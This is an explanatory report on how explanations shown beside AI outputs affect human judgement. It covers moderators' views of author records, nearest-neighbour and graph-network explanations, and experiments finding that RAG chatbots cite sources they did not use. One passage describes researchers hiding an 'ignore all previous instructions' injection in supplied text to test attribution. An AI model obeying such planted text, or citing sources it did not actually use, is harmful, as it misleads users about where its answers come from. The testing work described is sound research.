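In the next round, 190 people who had worked as moderators tried an interactive version. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.99 for ease of use, 3.97 for usefulness and 4.03 for their intention to use it. They had no other version to compare it with, so the ratings can't show what the author's history contributed.

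In the last round, Meske and Bunde did make a comparison, giving 180 people a web version with local explanations (highlighted words) and another 180 a version without them.

| Average rating | Without highlighted words | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived effort | 3.56 | 2.51 |
| Informativeness | 3.25 | 3.89 |
| Own understanding of the process | 3.61 | 3.92 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.39 | 3.94 |

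All four differences were statistically significant. The remaining 80 participants, all software developers, assessed the design principles, and 66 said they would use them in a suitable project.

This is direct evidence that people who moderate like highlighted words on such a screen, but only indirect evidence about context, because the comparison varied the highlighting and not the author's history. Meske and Bunde describe the groups only as with and without local explanations, so both groups probably saw the history charts, though they don't say so outright.

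Nobody asked the participants whether the history had driven the classification. To measure understanding, participants rated their own grasp of the "processes" involved, and someone who wrongly believed that the classifier had counted past offences could have given a high rating. This mistake would be most likely in the group without highlighting, if they did see the charts, because they had an author's history beside a classification and nothing that explained the classification. Meske and Bunde also note that they did not assess how the design affects performance in a real workplace. The study can't show whether the history led to better decisions.

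### An experiment that varied the context

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) did vary the context in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, but they studied car insurance and people who knew little about insurance or AI. Participants saw the price of a policy and a set of cards, each showing how much one feature raised or lowered that price, as calculated by SHAP. One model predicted the cost of a claim and another predicted the frequency of claims, and the price was the product of the two predictions.

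The researchers then added three kinds of information:

- A text at the top explained how the system sets a price and how to read the cards.
- A note from an insurance expert on each card explained how that feature can affect prices in general.
- An extra card told customers that the insurer asks for their gender but that the model doesn't use it.

The expert notes and the gender card are context because neither entered the calculation, while the text at the top partly describes the system. The researchers also added tools that let people re-sort the cards or see what the price would have been with another car. The screen had four versions: plain, with context, with exploration tools, and with both.

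They recruited 91 people aged 18 to 35, excluded 11 and assigned participants to the versions at random. Each participant advised a fictional customer, Marianne, who shares her car with her daughter, and answered 22 questions about the explanation while looking at the screen. Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, reports the results in detail:

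| | With context | Without context | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 22) | 15.49 | 14.34 | 0.06 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 6) | 4.68 | 3.96 | 0.0003 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if context made no difference. Context improved understanding by about one correct answer, with a p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, while the gain in satisfaction was clear. The exploration tools also raised satisfaction, from 4.11 to 4.53, but people who had them gave slightly fewer correct answers. Bove suggests that some of the satisfaction may come from low expectations, because people see insurance as opaque and may welcome any openness.

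One of the 22 questions, which asked whether the price depended on both drivers being women, comes close to directly testing whether people recognise context. But Bove reports only total scores, so readers can't tell how many people got it right with and without the gender card. The card also gave the answer, so a correct answer from someone who saw it wouldn't show that they could recognise unused information without a label. With 80 participants, the study was too small to compare the three kinds of context with one another.

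All of this is indirect evidence about a reviewer's decision, because the participants had to understand a price and had no case to decide or model to overrule. The experiment does show that satisfaction is a poor measure of what context contributes, since satisfaction rose far more clearly than understanding did. The same caution applies to the ratings that Meske and Bunde collected.

### Context for the next decision

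Context can also help with a decision made after the model's answer. A model may predict that a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high risk of chronic kidney disease. The doctor still has to choose a treatment, and the risk score doesn't determine which one.

Chari and colleagues have written two papers on this problem. *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (2021) describes a proof of concept for two situations, clinicians studying a population of patients and clinicians deciding what to do for a single patient. In both, clinicians often tie their decisions to guidelines, other medical knowledge or their own expertise. The system therefore draws on 17 recommendations that a program extracted from two chapters of the American Diabetes Association's guideline, which cover blood-sugar drugs and complications such as kidney disease.

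*Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) draws on advice from a medical expert on the team to identify three things to put in context: the patient, the predicted risk and the features that contributed to it. The system links the patient's clinical history to treatments that guidelines usually recommend for such people. It also explains what the predicted risk means for decisions, given normal practice on possible complications. To answer a question such as "What drugs to administer for chronic kidney disease?", it combines guideline text with the patient's data.

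Unlike an author's record, a guideline recommendation isn't evidence about the case being judged, so a doctor is unlikely to count it twice when she estimates a patient's risk of kidney disease. But if the screen shows kidney measurements that were among the model's inputs, the score already reflects them, and a doctor who raises her estimate on seeing them makes the same mistake as the reviewer who reached 95 per cent. To find out whether the guideline text improves treatment, someone would have to compare clinicians' choices with and without it.

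Moderators also make two decisions, first whether a post breaks the rules and then what to do about it. The record of the post's author may be relevant to either.

### What the author can add to the text

Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021) argue in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* that the words of a comment are often not enough to tell whether it is abusive. Their example is "Had an accident, women can't drive it seems!", which may be a woman laughing at herself or someone sneering at women. "You're a pig!" may be a remark about cleanliness, or a slur if the writer is addressing people of certain religions. Communities also have their own norms about acceptable words, and some invent slurs that outsiders don't recognise.

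The argument draws on studies of classifiers that received information about a post's author as input. Adding gender to one classifier of racist and sexist tweets barely raised its F1 score, from 73.89 to 73.93 per cent. In another study, adding a summary of each author's position in the network of followers raised the score from 72.28 to 75.09 per cent on racist tweets and from 72.09 to 82.75 per cent on sexist ones. Adding a representation of each commenter on a Greek news site had a smaller effect, raising the chance that the model ranked a random abusive comment above a random harmless one from 79.24 to 80.71 per cent.

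This evidence is indirect for a reviewer, because the information drove the models' answers and was never shown to a moderator. It does suggest that facts about authors can provide evidence that the text lacks, and that some of these facts are far more useful than others. But a moderator looking at a chart has to guess how much weight to give each fact, whereas a model learns this from thousands of labelled examples.

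Mishra and colleagues also set out five ethical considerations for models that use such information, and most of them apply to a moderator's screen too:

- **Generalising from traits.** A system that relies on gender or race may end up labelling every comment from one group as abusive.
- **Biased data.** If a dataset includes only a person's abusive comments, a model may simply learn to associate that person with abuse. A screen that lists only removed posts has the same fault. Three removals mean one thing for someone who has posted 40 times and another for someone who has posted 4,000 times.
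- **Observability.** Other users may notice that the system is quick to condemn a particular person or community, and report their harmless comments in order to silence them.
- **Privacy.** Detailed profiles can reveal people's identities, beliefs and roles in a community.
- **Purpose.** Mishra and colleagues prefer methods that use information about authors to judge comments over methods that classify the authors themselves as abusive. They warn that a platform might bar people even from conversations meant to repair the harm, simply because of their past abuse.

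### When a record prejudices the reading

The calculation with likelihood ratios treats the record as a separate fact with a fixed weight. A moderator may not be able to keep it separate. Suppose a flagged post ends with "See you all Thursday". Someone who reads it without knowing the author may find the line neutral. Someone who has just seen three removals may hear a threat in it and treat the threat as evidence with a ratio of 2. If she then adds the record as well, her odds are

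0.25 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 12

or 92 per cent, when the right answer is still 86. She knows exactly what the classifier used, but she has counted the record twice anyway, once as a record and once as a tone of voice. This is an argument about what could happen, and neither Meske and Bunde nor Bove and colleagues tested it. A direct test would compare how moderators with and without the record interpret the same words.

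Even a moderator who weighs the record perfectly will make errors that affect some authors more than others. In the example with 1,000 posts and a threshold of 80 per cent, she removes eight harmless posts, all by authors with records. The 72 harmless flagged posts by other authors stay up, and so do 112 hateful ones. Each wrong removal lengthens the author's record and may make the next removal more likely. As wrongly removed posts accumulate, the record also becomes weaker evidence.

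One reply is that a network's rules may make the record relevant. A rule might prohibit a campaign of harassment in which no single post would be serious enough to remove, or it might prescribe a warning for a first offence and a suspension for a fourth. A moderator who ignored the record would then misapply the rules. But a rule about penalties justifies consulting the record to choose the penalty, not to decide what an ambiguous sentence means.

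Using a commenter's record only to set the penalty would avoid much of the prejudice, but it partly conflicts with the advice of Mishra and colleagues, who are comfortable with using information about commenters to interpret a comment and more worried about penalties that follow people around. Their own examples suggest a way to narrow the disagreement. Knowing who is speaking in the driving joke, or whom the pig remark addresses, helps a reader understand that comment. A list of past removals shows only what the commenter has tended to do, which is weaker evidence about the comment and more likely to bias how it is read. A reviewer who can see only one should therefore usually prefer the surrounding conversation to the record.

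## When are similar cases and network neighbours part of the cause?

Similar cases and network neighbours are part of the cause if the system computes its answer from them, but they are context if a separate search adds them afterwards, and the screen can look the same either way.

### Similar cases that vote

Suppose a moderator sees a flagged post with the five most similar posts from the network's archive listed below it. Earlier moderators judged four of them hateful and one harmless.

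A nearest-neighbour classifier could have produced this screen. It stores labelled examples, measures how far a new post is from each of them, and scores the post by the share of its nearest examples that are labelled hateful. If it uses the five nearest and four are hateful, the score is 0.80, just enough to flag the post. If an engineer deletes one of those four and the sixth-nearest example, which replaces it, is harmless, the score falls to 0.60.

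A neural network could have produced the same screen. It scores the post from its text alone, and a search tool then finds the five most similar posts in the archive. Deleting one of them changes the list but not the score. (The archived posts may still have influenced the network during training, which only retraining can test.)

| Change to the archive | Nearest-neighbour score | Neural network score |
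|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Delete a hateful neighbour; the next nearest is harmless | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Relabel a hateful neighbour as harmless | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Delete a post far from the new one | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The difference affects how a moderator should use the list. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, the score of 0.80 is the share of hateful posts in the list, so she should not count them as separate evidence. With the neural network, the earlier moderators' judgements are evidence that the score doesn't include. The two still overlap somewhat, because the search and the network both depend on the words of the post.

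Even when the neighbours vote on the answer, they show which cases decided it but not why the program treated those cases as close. The program often measures distance between lists of numbers that a neural network has computed, and these lists are as hard to interpret as any other part of the network.

A designer can also run the search on the neural network's own internal numbers. The results then show which posts the network represents in similar ways. That is a better reason to call them an explanation than a shared topic. The results still don't drive the answer, because the network would give the same score if the archive were empty.

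In *Enabling Informational Autonomy through Explanation of Content Moderation*, Sontheimer, Schäfer and Mandl (2022) built an interface where people type in a message and see how a classifier labels it, along with similar messages "for explanation". The classifier is a neural network based on HASOC, a benchmark for detecting hateful and offensive content. Such a network normally computes its answer from the message and its trained weights, so the similar messages are probably context. Deleting them and rerunning the classifier would show whether they affect the label.

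In a qualitative evaluation with experts, Sontheimer and colleagues found that the system could help bridge the gap between people and AI. This is indirect evidence, because an interface can help users even if they are wrong about what the similar messages did.

### Neighbours who rate films and books

The early experiments on showing neighbours come from recommender systems that use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose three such people gave a film 5, 4 and 2 stars, and their similarity to the user is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The prediction is the average rating weighted by similarity:

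(0.9·5 + 0.6·4 + 0.5·2) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 3.95

If the third person had given 5 stars instead of 2, the prediction would be 4.7. The neighbours' ratings therefore drive the recommendation, so a chart of them is a causal explanation.

In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared ways of explaining film recommendations, including charts of neighbours' ratings. They found that some of these charts made people more inclined to see a film. In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney tested whether such displays also helped people judge an item accurately. Their participants rated a book after seeing only an explanation, then rated it again after learning more about it. Neighbours' ratings led people to overrate the books.

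People who believed that the neighbours had produced the recommendation were right, but the displays still persuaded them to expect too much of the book. These experiments are therefore indirect evidence about contextual explanations. They do show that an explanation can give the real cause and still lead to a worse judgement.

On social networks, the same kind of label can be either causal or contextual. In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) showed 237 people music recommendations with labels such as "X, Y and 2 friends like this", and varied how much social information the labels gave. A service might recommend a band because those friends like it, or it might choose the band from the user's listening history and look up the friends afterwards. The label would be true either way. Sharma and Cosley studied how the labels affected people's decisions, which is indirect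 evidence about what people think caused a recommendation.

### Photographs that decide the label

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, ran a larger experiment with examples that drove the answer. They compared four image classifiers:

- **ResNet-50** is an ordinary neural network and shows no examples.
- **kNN** compares a photograph with every training image and chooses the most common class among the 20 nearest.
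- **EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr** take the 50 nearest images and re-rank them by how well five pairs of small patches match, such as the beaks of two birds. The top 20 then vote. The two classifiers find the matching patches in different ways.

Users of kNN and the two patch-matching classifiers saw up to five of the images that had voted for the winning class, so these images were part of the cause. In an earlier study, a separate procedure found the nearest examples afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues note that those examples "do *not* reflect a classifier's decisions".

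However, users never saw the images that had voted for other classes. If 11 of the 20 neighbours were cabs and nine were tow trucks, the screen would show five cabs and a confidence of 55 per cent. All five images would be real causes of the answer, but the user could not see that the alternative was a tow truck.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed responses from 709 people recruited online, about 60 for each type of explanation on each of two sets of photographs. One set, from ImageNet, shows everyday objects and animals, and the other shows 200 species of bird. Each participant saw 30 photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was correct. The researchers drew the photographs equally from correct and incorrect classifications, so someone who accepted every label would score about 50 per cent.

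Some participants saw the neighbours chosen by the patch-matching classifiers without the boxes marking the matching patches. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| What participants saw with the label | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (ResNet-50) | 81.56 | 65.50 |
| kNN neighbours | 75.76 | 64.75 |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, no boxes | 77.72 | 64.12 |
| EMD-Corr neighbours with boxes | 78.87 | 67.64 |
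| CHM-Corr neighbours, no boxes | 77.56 | 65.72 |
| CHM-Corr neighbours with boxes | 77.23 | 69.72 |

On ImageNet, people who saw no examples did best. Most participants already knew what most of the objects looked like, and the examples seem to have hurt the judgement of those who saw them. On birds, which are much harder for lay people, both groups that saw boxes did significantly better than every group that saw none. But the groups judged different photographs and mistakes made by different classifiers, so the explanations may not account for all of these differences.

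The bird results also show that kNN neighbours made people more likely to agree with the classifier, whether or not it was right. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw kNN neighbours rejected its label 33 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people without examples and 53 per cent for people who saw CHM-Corr neighbours with boxes. When it was right, people who saw kNN neighbours accepted about 96 per cent of its labels, compared with 90 per cent for people without examples and 86 per cent for people who saw CHM-Corr's boxes.

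Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the nearest images are chosen for their similarity to the photograph, so they resemble it even when the label is wrong. The patch-matching classifiers showed more varied images, and their boxes sometimes showed that a match was based on the background, which gave users a reason to doubt the label.

ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both labelled a photograph of a tow truck as a cab. Everyone who saw the label without examples rejected it, but three of the six people who saw EMD-Corr's neighbours, with or without boxes, accepted it. The paper reports six people in the group without examples, though its figure may list the same three people twice. With so few users, this case can only illustrate the pattern.

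The study is indirect evidence about context, since the examples did drive the labels and nobody asked participants what had caused those labels. Similar cases found after the answer are also chosen to resemble the case, so they could plausibly make people too trusting in the same way. Replacing them with the neighbours that actually voted would show the real cause, but it might not fix the excess trust.

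### An account three links away

Cause and context are harder to separate in a picture of an author's network, because the model may use only some of the accounts shown. An author's contacts can be an input, as they were in Mosca and colleagues' social model. Wich's dissertation on detecting abusive language also describes social network data as a relevant feature for classification. In a graph neural network, which contacts can affect the answer depends on how the model is built.

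A graph is a set of nodes, such as accounts, joined by links. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, its features, and updates them in layers. In each layer, a node combines its own numbers with those of its direct neighbours from the layer before. A common form of the update rule for a node v is

new hᵥ = φ(W₁ · old hᵥ + W₂ · average old h of v's direct neighbours)

Here h is a node's list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are weights set during training, and φ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

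In an invented example, four accounts form a chain. Ana is linked to Ben, Ben to Cleo, and Cleo to Dan. Each account has one feature, which is 1 if the network has removed its posts before and 0 otherwise. Only Dan's is 1. Ana has just written a post, and the classifier will use her final number as part of its score. To keep the arithmetic short, both weights are ½ and φ leaves its input unchanged.

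| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

In the first layer, Cleo takes half the average of Ben's 0 and Dan's 1, which is 0.25. In the second layer, part of that 0.25 reaches Ben. Ana's second update uses Ben's number from the first layer, which was still 0, so nothing about Dan has reached her. If Dan had no past removals, Ana's number would still be 0.

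The same calculation shows how much each account can affect Ana. The next table gives her final number if only the named account starts with a 1.

| Account with past removals | Links from Ana | With two layers | With three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana herself | 0 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.469 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Dan | 3 | 0 | 0.031 |

A picture of everyone within three links of Ana would include Dan, perhaps in red because of his past removals. If the model has two layers, he is context. If the engineers add a third layer, he becomes a weak cause, but the picture stays the same, so a moderator can't tell which he is unless she knows how many layers the model has. Researchers use the same limit when they explain such models. For example, the experiments in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explain a node's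 classification by starting from the part of the graph within l links of the node, where l is the number of graph convolution layers.

The limit applies only to information that travels through the layers. If one of Cleo's features is the number of accounts she follows that have past removals, Dan's record can reach Ana through Cleo in two layers. Some graph neural networks also scale what a node passes on by how many links it has. In those networks, deleting Dan's account would change what Cleo passes to Ben, and therefore Ana's number, even if Dan's record had no effect. A test of the record should change the record and leave the link in place.

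### How GNNExplainer selects links

A popular author may have thousands of accounts within two links, and most of them barely affect the score, so being within range doesn't mean that an account mattered. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced a method for finding the links and features that most influenced a particular prediction.

The method starts from the computation graph, G_c, which is the part of the graph that the model uses for that prediction, and looks for a small part of it, G_S, that keeps the prediction as certain as possible. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the objective as maximising

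MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y | G_c) − H(Y | G_S)

MI is mutual information, Y is the prediction, and H measures how uncertain the prediction is when the model's input is only the given part of the graph. The first term is constant for a trained model, so the method in effect searches for the G_S that leaves the prediction least uncertain.

Trying every possible part would take too long, so GNNExplainer gives each link a number between 0 and 1, called a mask value, which weakens the link when the model runs. According to *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), methods of this kind set initial mask values, run the model on the weakened graph, and measure how far the result is from the original prediction. They then adjust the mask values in small steps to reduce that error, and keep the k links with the highest values. Extra terms in GNNExplainer's objective favour keeping few links and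 mask values close to 0 or 1. A second mask does the same for features.

This is much better evidence of a cause than a picture of the neighbourhood, because it comes from changing the model's inputs and observing the output. But as *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) points out, the approach implies that only one region of the graph matters and that the rest can be removed without affecting the prediction. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* describes the objective as capturing sufficiency, so the selected links are enough to produce the prediction but may not be necessary for it.

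For example, if Ana is linked to two accounts with past removals and either link is enough to get her post flagged, GNNExplainer might select only one link. A moderator who saw that link highlighted might wrongly conclude that the post would have stayed up without it.

Counterfactual methods address that question by looking for a change to the graph that alters the model's answer. Many only remove links, but *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares methods that can also add them. Adding links matters when the cause is a missing link. For example, if a model lowers the scores of authors who follow long-standing accounts, a newcomer's post may be flagged partly because she follows none. Highlighting her existing links can't reveal that.

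### Testing a link by hand

Some tools let a person make the change directly. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025) demonstrates such a tool on Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. The model had classified a theory paper as one about neural networks. Three of the paper's four neighbours had the same wrong classification, so the user suspected they were responsible. The user then deleted the link to one that GNNExplainer had marked as influential. According to *InteractiveGNNExplainer*, this confirmed the link's influence and provided evidence that errors propagate through the graph.

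The deletion is direct evidence that the link mattered to the model, but it doesn't establish that the error spread from the neighbours. A standard graph neural network passes numbers between neighbouring papers, not the labels it finally gives them. The neighbours' wrong labels are therefore context, even though the data behind those labels helped cause the result. All four papers might contain similar wording that the model associates with neural networks, in which case it would mislabel them for the same reason without any error passing between them.

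That demonstration didn't test how people in general read graph explanations. In a user study in *GnnXemplar* (2025), 60 participants with at least basic knowledge of machine learning each made five comparisons, 300 in all, between a written rule and one or more pictures of parts of a graph. The rule and the pictures described the same model's general behaviour, and the researchers kept their content as similar as they could so that only the format would differ.

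Participants compared how interpretable the two formats were. Their comparisons are indirect evidence about context, because a person can find a picture easy to interpret and still be wrong about which accounts in it affected the score. A direct test would show people the chain from Ana to Dan beside a two-layer model's answer and ask whether Dan's past removals had changed that answer.

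## Do the sources a chatbot shows tell where its answer came from?

A link beside a chatbot's answer may lead to a page that drove the answer or to one that merely agrees with it.

Suppose the moderator asks a chatbot how long the network suspends an author for a third offence. The chatbot replies "Fourteen days" and links to the network's rules, which do set a fourteen-day suspension. She can see that the page supports the answer, but not whether the figure came from the page or from the model's memory, meaning what it learned in training. This would matter if the network raised the suspension to thirty days. A chatbot that uses the page would give the new figure, while one that answers from memory might still reply "Fourteen days" next to a link that contradicts it.

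### Support and use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the model also received the document and the document causally influenced the statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, similarly distinguish corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which caused the model to write it.

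| | The model used the page | The model did not use the page |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the answer** | The figure came from the rules | The rules give the same figure, but it came from memory |
| **The page does not support the answer** | The rules set fourteen days for a fourth offence, and the chatbot applied it to a third | The page covers appeals and gives no figure |

Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a citation is faithful only if the source both supports the answer and influenced it. A link to the misapplied rule would therefore be unfaithful because the rule doesn't support the answer, even though it caused it.

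Anyone can read a source to see whether it supports the answer, but finding out whether the model used it requires an intervention, such as changing "fourteen" to "thirty" in the text the model receives and asking again to see whether the answer changes.

Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is true often needs only a source that supports it. The network's own rules are good evidence for the length of a suspension, however the chatbot arrived at its figure. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) therefore go too far when they argue, in *Cited but Unused*, that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. But the rules don't show that the chatbot consults them, so the moderator can't assume that its next answer will follow them.

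### How the link gets there

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program finds documents related to the question and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers. If the model takes a figure from one of those documents and cites it, the citation identifies a cause of the answer.

The model can also receive the document, answer from memory, and then cite whichever document seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The document was available but did not affect the answer, like the word "Thursday" in the river-district post.

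Other systems wait until the model has written an answer, then search for pages that match it. Wallat and colleagues describe such citations as unfaithful by design. Some of these systems give the model documents before it writes, but then run a second, independent search for the links, so the pages shown may not be the ones the model received. A page found this way is context, unless it was also in the model's training data and influenced the answer through training.

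### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 2024 Cohere model built for RAG. They gave it real questions that Wikipedia can answer, each with the five best-matching passages, and it wrote answers with citations. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin" for a question about the largest penguin, added it to the end of a different document and asked again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words.

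They counted only the repeat runs in which the model used the phrase again, which were 63 to 70 per cent of the total. In those runs, it cited the altered document

- 57 per cent of the time if the document was relevant but the first answer had not cited it,
- 55 per cent if the first answer had cited it for something else, and
- 12 per cent if it was a random document.

The first figure is the rate at which the model cited documents that someone had tampered with. The paper's abstract describes it as "up to 57% of the citations", which readers could easily mistake for the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

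*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. The control was important for documents that the first answer had already cited elsewhere. On one set of questions, the model cited all 69 such documents in the control run, because the researchers had picked documents that it was already citing. It cited 58 of them after the words were planted, which would have looked like strong evidence of word matching without the control. Counting only citations attached to the sentence in question avoids this problem.

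For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the planted words account for the whole effect. The citation moved to the document containing the planted words for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

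Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test doesn't quite establish this. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article both times and put the wrong citation number after it the second time, in which case the first citation was faithful. The test does show that a few matching words can determine which source the model cites, so a citation is weak evidence of what the model used.

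*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying the internals of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It uses activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal values during a run to find which parts affect the citation. Those parts relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the document mentioned the same person or thing.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one.

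### Changing the fact on the page

Abbas and colleagues ran a test much closer to the moderator's. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the supplied passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

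They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 questions each. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
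| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. A reader therefore can't take a citation as a sign that the model used the source.

The percentages of claims from memory are less certain than the citation rates because they depend on how far the date was moved. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6 per cent when the date was moved by two to five years, 8.2 per cent (the figure in the table) for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 per cent for 120 to 200 years. This suggests that the model sometimes answered from memory because the edited passage looked wrong. In those cases, it might well have used the passage if the date had been left unchanged.

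The largest Qwen model also produced 140 answers that included both dates and a note that the source seemed mistaken. The table counts these as claims from the passages. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3 to 20 per cent.

Developers often check citations with a program that estimates whether a passage implies a statement. Abbas and colleagues found that such a program could not separate the two kinds of claim better than chance. They attribute this to the structure of the problem, since a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary pages, where a used source and an unused one can support the answer equally well, but it doesn't explain this result, because the editing had removed the original date from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for claims from memory contained the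 date in the answer. Searching each passage for that date would have caught all 35, so the checking program was also bad at judging support.

These experiments directly test whether models use what they cite. But all the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and most are small, so the rates should not be applied to current commercial chatbots.

### Removing sentences to find the cause

ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, looks for the cause of a statement without relying on the model's own citations. The name can mislead because "context" here means the text supplied to the model, which, unlike the information in a contextual explanation, may well drive the answer.

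Suppose the chatbot received a rules page with three sentences. One sets the fourteen-day suspension, one describes an author whom the network suspended for two weeks, and one explains how to appeal. ContextCite keeps the question and the finished answer fixed, removes a random selection of the sentences, and calculates the probability that the model would generate the same answer without them. It repeats this several times, then converts each probability to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which can take any value and so suit a statistical model that adds up effects.

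| Sentences kept | Probability of "Fourteen days" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, example, appeal | 0.95 | 3 |
| Rule, example | 0.95 | 3 |
| Rule, appeal | 0.88 | 2 |
| Example, appeal | 0.27 | −1 |
| Appeal | 0.12 | −2 |

Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, much as LIME does with features. In this invented case, the rule scores 4, the example 1 and the appeal 0, so the rule was the main cause and the sentence about appeals was irrelevant.

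Real documents have too many sentences to try every selection. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 random selections were enough to estimate the scores. So few are enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which lets the fitting procedure, LASSO, set most of the scores to zero. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer.

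Removing sentences in random groups also helps with redundancy. Suppose two sentences both give the fourteen-day rule, and the log-odds are 3 if either is present and −2 if both are missing. Removing one at a time changes nothing, so each would score 0. Across random selections, though, each sentence raises the log-odds by 5 whenever the other is missing, which is half the time, so a plain linear fit would give each a score of 2.5.

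Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They compared methods by removing the sentences each ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the original statement fell. ContextCite did at least as well as the alternatives, even with only 32 selections. One alternative ranked sentences by how similar their meaning was to the statement's, which resembles how a search finds links for a finished answer.

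ContextCite can also identify text that influenced an answer without supporting it. The researchers hid instructions in the supplied text, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, to make the model give a different answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95 per cent of the time. A tool that searches only for supporting evidence would be unlikely to show it.

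Memory is harder to deal with than redundant sentences because removing text from the input doesn't remove it. If the model's weights also contain the fourteen-day figure, "Fourteen days" may remain a likely answer after every relevant sentence is removed, even if the model used the page the first time. Abbas and colleagues tested a simpler method, related to ContextCite, that removes one passage at a time. They measured how well it distinguished claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models.

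Their best methods compared the model's probabilities with and without the passages, exactly where the date appeared, and averaged 0.79. But Abbas and colleagues say that even these methods measure what the model knew rather than what it used. A moderator also couldn't run any of these methods on a chatbot that shows only its finished text.

### Tools that search after the answer

Some tools openly search for matches once the answer is complete. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Because the data is public, OLMoTrace can compare an answer with everything the model was trained on, which was 3.2 billion documents for the largest OLMo model at the time.

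The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those that are longest and have the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer as a whole. Tracing an average answer took about 4.5 seconds.

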